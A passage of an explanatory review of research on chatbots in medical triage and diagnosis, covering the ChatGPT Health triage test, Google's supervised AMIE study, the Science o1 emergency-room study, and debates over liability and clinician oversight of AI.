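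OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which it says "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). A follow-up by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, partly supports the objection. They point out that the 52% comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers. The case was under-triaged in 33 of them, and 28 of those concerned asthma. The test also demanded a one-letter answer and forbade clarifying questions.

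Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of the four scenarios to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health. The models under-triaged 17% of cases in the original format. When the cases were rewritten as a patient might describe them, the models under-triaged 50% if they answered in ordinary prose and 21% if they had to choose a letter. The prose answers typically advised the patient to be seen that day, or to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Graders had to record such advice as care within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as under-triage.

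The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general, but that does not make chatbots safe for judging how urgently a patient needs care. In every format, the models usually rated one asthma scenario as less than an emergency, although a physician who reviewed the answers thought same-day care was defensible. Conditional advice also works only if the patient takes the reading it depends on and acts on the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and get answers. Bean's participants could have such conversations with the models and still did badly, but those models were older.

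Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is stricter than Rodman about patients' use of chatbots. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he reviews the Oxford and ChatGPT Health studies and concludes that patients should not currently use public models for diagnosis or triage. Rodman accepts a chatbot's second opinion on a diagnosis as a way to start a conversation with the doctor. Ranji's rule is safer for someone deciding whether to seek care at all, but Rodman's is reasonable for someone who has an appointment soon, because the doctor can correct the chatbot's mistakes.

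### Can a frightened patient tell yellow from red?

None of Rodman's stoplight examples covers the most urgent question, whether to go to hospital, so a frightened patient would have to classify it herself. Less urgent conversations can also change colour. Suppose a woman asks about the side effects of amlodipine, which is a green question. She learns that it can make ankles swell, notices that hers are swollen and asks whether the drug is the cause. That is yellow at best. Then she asks whether to stop taking it, which is red. The chatbot may answer all three questions in the same confident tone.

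Ramaswamy's team advises people with worrying symptoms, such as chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state, to seek medical care directly. This advice is easier to follow under stress because it depends on the symptom.

Rodman's red category seems to conflict with the models' high scores on written management cases in the management trial by Goh and colleagues and in a later study in Science. His reasons for the category are that red questions are highly contextual and that the models "aren't trained for" them. The scores cast doubt on the second reason but not the first, because written cases already include the relevant facts. A patient who asks whether her prescription is right may not know how well her kidneys work or why her doctor rejected the alternative. She would also have trouble noticing an omission. If future models can use the full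 medical record reliably, some red questions may become yellow.

### Triadic care and the AMIE study

Rodman hopes that chatbots will eventually become part of the relationship between patient and doctor, an arrangement he calls triadic care. Another WNYC caller described an app his primary care doctor uses to keep track of patients. It reminded him to check his blood sugar after a procedure, and he contacted his doctors when the reading was very high. Rodman said he hoped the field would go in this direction. For now, he writes, doctors and patients routinely use AI without telling each other, and he urges both to be open about it. Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, likewise wants his patients to show him their chats, Benton reports.

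Rodman helped lead a test of a closely supervised form of triadic care at his own hospital, in partnership with Google. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, chatted by text with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE works much like Rodman's interview method. It asks about the complaint, asks further questions to distinguish between the likely diagnoses, and summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. It then presents possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor receives the transcript and a summary before the visit.

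A physician supervised every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No chat had to be stopped, but supervisors spoke to the patient three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. One hundred chats are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. Even if 3% of such chats called for a stop, about one in twenty sets of 100 would contain none.

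Three internists, including Rodman, later reviewed the charts to establish each patient's final diagnosis. Among the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, that diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and first in 56%. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. Since the doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before the visit, some of the agreement may reflect its influence on them.

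Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the appropriateness and safety of their management plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's account of the results, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) attribute this to the doctors' ability to examine the patient and read the medical record. The team did not show AMIE's management plans to patients or doctors, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when patients act on an answer to a red question.

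The doctors' reactions support Rodman's advice to use chatbots for preparation. Doctors who had been able to read AMIE's material returned 44 survey responses. They rated the material helpful in 75% of these and said in 57% that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In interviews, doctors said that these patients arrived with clearer accounts of their problem and less anxiety than patients who had searched online. These are the doctors' impressions, and they completed surveys for only 61% of the visits.

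The participants were safer to advise than the general public because they had been screened, unlike users of a public chatbot. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, so the study did not test the kind of case that ChatGPT Health got wrong. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose primary language was not English, and anyone who had only a phone. Two people passed the screening but turned out during the chat to have a concern related to pregnancy or mental health that did not match the reason on file for their visit.

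Every participant used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group and cannot show whether AMIE led to better visits, faster diagnoses or calmer patients than usual care would have. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. The participants knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected how they behaved and rated the system. Supervising every chat also took a physician's time, so this form of triadic care would be hard to offer widely. The study did not test whether AMIE is safe without supervision.

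## Evidence before clinical use, and who answers for mistakes

Rodman co-led a study, published in Science in April 2026, that compared doctors with OpenAI's o1 models. He and his colleagues concluded that the models now need prospective trials, which researchers plan in advance and which follow patients through their treatment. Several news outlets instead reported in their headlines that AI had beaten emergency doctors.

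### The emergency-room test

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments, five of them on written cases. The sixth used the records of 76 randomly selected patients who had come to the emergency room at Rodman's hospital and were later admitted to a ward or intensive care. The team gave o1 and two internal medicine physicians the text that each record contained at three points. The first was triage, when the record held little more than a nurse's note, the main complaint and the vital signs. By the second, it also included the emergency doctors' notes and test results, and by the third, the admission notes.

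The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at every stage. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from a human. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
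| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission. The percentages are based on few patients. At triage, o1 was correct for 51 patients and the two physicians for 42 and 38. At admission, o1 was correct for only two more patients than the better physician.

The gap was much wider in management. On the five cases from the earlier management trial by Goh and colleagues, the preview version of o1 scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources and 41% for doctors using GPT-4. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the paper, argues that the gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better. The scoring supports that doubt because it deducted no points for bad suggestions, including unnecessary tests. Peter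 Brodeur himself warned that AI tends to suggest such tests, which can do more harm than good, according to Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*.

The researchers also toned down their claims before publication. Their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported superhuman performance in every experiment. In the *Science* version, they dropped the word "superhuman" and acknowledged that the model did not always improve on its predecessors.

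### Why Rodman asks for trials

Rodman told reporters that he felt "a little bit queasy about how some of these results might be used", and that nobody should conclude from them that "we do not need doctors" (Vox, *A major new study found AI outperformed doctors in ER diagnosis*, 2026). His co-author Arjun Manrai expected some companies to use the results that way.

The study's design justifies the caution. The model and the physicians worked only from text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see how distressed a patient is and look at the scans. Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency-room experiment as a proof of concept, because decisions there are often more about how urgently to treat patients and where to send them than about the final diagnosis. The experiment used existing records, so nobody acted on the model's lists of possible diagnoses. If doctors had used them, some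 patients might have benefited from earlier diagnoses, or the longer lists might have led to needless tests. The researchers want trials to measure safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy.

Rodman was less guarded in one interview, for Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, where he said, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." The test used real records that the researchers had not tidied up, but it took place outside patient care. He conceded that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

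Kristen Panthagani, who is completing her training in emergency medicine, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the experiment tested internists, not emergency doctors. Internists have less practice working from a triage note, and they caught up with the model at admission, the stage they normally handle. This pattern fits her explanation, but it would also appear if the fuller records made diagnosis easier for everyone, and two physicians are too few to tell which explanation is right.

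Panthagani's other main objection is that an emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. If a patient has chest pain, the doctor lists a heart attack ahead of heartburn, even when heartburn is more likely. A list made this way can be right for triage even if it misses the final diagnosis. She would rather know how often the model misses deadly conditions.

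Another experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring that. For 18 teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in lists based on triage information. The preview version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4, senior doctors or residents. The evidence that o1 is better than doctors at triage is therefore weakest for missed diagnoses of this kind, which are the errors that matter most at that stage.

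Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients receive the wrong answers. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the paper does not analyse whether errors were concentrated among, for example, elderly patients or people who don't speak English. A hospital with many such patients could not assume it would get the same accuracy.

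A trial can also show that better answers do not improve patients' outcomes. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial of a language model in Kenyan primary care clinics. The model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the main clinical outcome, so grading only the notes would have made the model look successful.

### Second opinions that are sometimes wrong

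In a 2026 editorial for BMJ Quality & Safety, *We need a new paradigm to think about generative AI*, Rodman and Zwaan set out what researchers should compare. They object to treating a language model like an older diagnostic program whose accuracy researchers can measure once, because the model's performance can change with the context. They also object to testing it like a trainee who will take charge of patients, since they see no compelling evidence that models can manage patients independently.

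Rodman and Zwaan think both approaches wrongly expect the model to be infallible. A colleague's second opinion can improve a doctor's decisions even though the doctor knows it may be mistaken. A model could help in the same way if its weaknesses differ from the doctor's. For instance, the model might give due weight to how common each disease is in general, while the doctor knows what is common locally. A disagreement between them could prompt a closer look. Rodman and Zwaan therefore want to know whether doctors perform better with the model than without it, even when it makes mistakes.

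This is a sensible test for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot. The result depends on how doctors handle the model's mistakes, which Qazi's trial showed can lower doctors' scores considerably. The test also doesn't measure how well the model performs alone. In the earlier invented example, a doctor and a model that settled their disagreements by coin toss would pass, even though patients would do better if the doctor always followed the model.

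In an earlier article for the health news site STAT, Manrai and Rodman argued that an AI second-opinion service could already help. They wrote that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables an estimated 795,000 Americans each year, and that about 15 diseases, many of them common, account for half of the serious harm. They also described a boy with chronic pain whom 17 doctors had failed to diagnose. His mother gave ChatGPT his MRI reports and history, and it suggested tethered cord syndrome, which a neurosurgeon confirmed and operated on. Rodman made a narrower claim in I.M. Matters' *Is AI OK for IM?* (2024). He said that models could give "pretty good second opinions" in very complex cases, and that an experienced internist could learn something from those opinions.

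The article and the editorial both accept that a fallible opinion can be worth having. But the number of misdiagnoses shows only how much a good service could achieve, and newspapers are more likely to report the boy's case than one in which a chatbot led a family to pursue the wrong diagnosis. Rodman's diagnostic trial, published later in 2024, found no clear benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. A service that merely offered them the model would have failed the editorial's test on that evidence, though the structured exchange that Everett and colleagues tested might have passed. The two positions are therefore compatible if a hospital introduces the service as part of a trial, but the STAT argument alone does not justify offering it as routine care.

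### Liability, duty and the power to catch an error

When a doctor follows a model's bad advice, legal liability determines who must compensate the patient. Professional responsibility is the doctor's duty to justify the decision to patients and colleagues. Neither gives the doctor the time, information or other means needed to catch the error.

Angelo reports that Rodman told the Guardian AI diagnoses have no formal framework for accountability. He is broadly right about liability. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that the physician might be liable as the final decision maker, the hospital for using an unsafe tool or failing to train its staff, and the developer for a flawed system. It adds that guidance on dividing responsibility fairly is still needed.

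As a general statement, however, it leaves out the European Union's AI Act, which does divide up duties. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, developers are mainly responsible for a system's safety, and the institution that uses it must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a hospital that person is usually a clinician, who did not design the system and cannot independently verify it.

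Rodman also said that patients "want humans to guide them through life or death decisions" and difficult choices about treatment. Many patients want a physician to oversee AI, although Panthagani mentions surveys in which some people trust AI as much as or more than a doctor for a diagnosis. Patients' wish for human guidance is a good reason to have a doctor explain the options and help them choose, but it does not make the doctor better at noticing the model's mistakes.

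Rodman co-signed a more detailed position for the Society of General Internal Medicine, a US professional body. In *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, Crowe, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask clinicians not to base decisions on generative AI unless they are confident they can justify those decisions to patients and peers. They ask developers to hold their tools to the performance standards expected of clinical staff, make outputs easy to verify, and pay for clinical trials and studies of real-world outcomes. They also ask health organisations to monitor the tools in use, resist replacing staff with them, and leave the final decision with physicians whatever the AI recommends.

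In the statement, Crowe and colleagues want developers to build tools that doctors can trust as pilots trust GPS when planning a flight. They reject the expectation that doctors will simply "supervise" AI by checking its output for mistakes. They doubt that physicians will always recognise when a tool performs badly, and they do not want supervision to replace physicians' present work.

That comparison is hard to reconcile with Rodman's later work. In their editorial, he and Zwaan treat infallibility as the wrong expectation, and he tells doctors to verify complex answers because models still make mistakes. The GPS standard could be a long-term goal for developers, but until they meet it, doctors have to do much of the checking that the society did not want to assign to them.

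### Does "clinician in the loop" protect patients?

US and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist reads a thyroid scan as showing a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags the cyst as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

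In this example, the threat of a lawsuit pushes the doctor towards the machine's answer even when her own judgement is better. Training her to calibrate her trust in AI would not remove that pressure. The problem also extends beyond regulated imaging software, because the generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator has approved.

Rodman agrees with part of this objection, since the society's statement had already warned against relying on doctors as supervisors 18 months before the BMJ analysis. But the statement also gives physicians the final decision, which makes them obvious people to blame for mistakes. Nicholson Price, a law professor, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that placing final responsibility on the physician poorly reflects how modern medicine works.

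Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists what a clinician needs to catch errors: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical means of intervening. A doctor who consults a chatbot in a busy clinic usually has the authority and the means, because she can ignore the answer. She often lacks time to check it, and she rarely knows how accurate the model is for her particular patient. Rodman's proposals address her lack of knowledge more than her lack of time. Hospitals could give doctors more time by scheduling fewer patients, but that would use up some of the capacity AI is supposed to create.

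Emanuel and his co-authors make a different objection in their JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that doctors who correct a more accurate model will probably make its results worse. According to Medical Economics, besides the analysis of 106 experiments, they cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

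Much of their evidence has the same weaknesses as the Science study. In one comparison they cite, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Their best example is a randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This trial involved real patients, but adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than managing someone with several illnesses. In its statement, the society cites what appears to be the same trial and accepts that care following a set protocol can beat usual care. It adds that automating clinical decisions requires rigorous evaluation standards, which did not yet exist.

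According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, responded to the essay by asking whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His question is about what patients want and does not address the essay's claim about accuracy.

Rodman's experiments offer a better but incomplete reply. In Everett's trial, doctors who used the structured exchange did not score significantly worse than GPT-4 alone, so a doctor's involvement need not make results much worse, at least on written cases. The NOHARM calculation suggests that combining a doctor's plan with a model's could work better than using either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced generative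 AI system, so practice might improve their results.

None of this shows that real doctors improve on a strong model's decisions, and neither does the Science study, in which no doctor worked with o1. Rodman says patients want human guidance, but a doctor could guide a patient through a decision while leaving the diagnosis to the model. He has not said what hospitals should do if the model does better in a trial without the doctor's corrections.

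Finding out would require a trial that compares doctors alone, doctors with the model, and the model alone. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit such tests in real clinics. epocrates notes that regulation and liability law are still based on the assumption that a human supervises the AI, although Angelo reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicine without a physician's involvement. If the model treated patients alone, a hospital or developer would have to accept the responsibility that now usually falls on the doctor. In its statement, the society asks developers to pay for trials but not to accept liability. Rodman, in calling for trials, does not say who should accept it.
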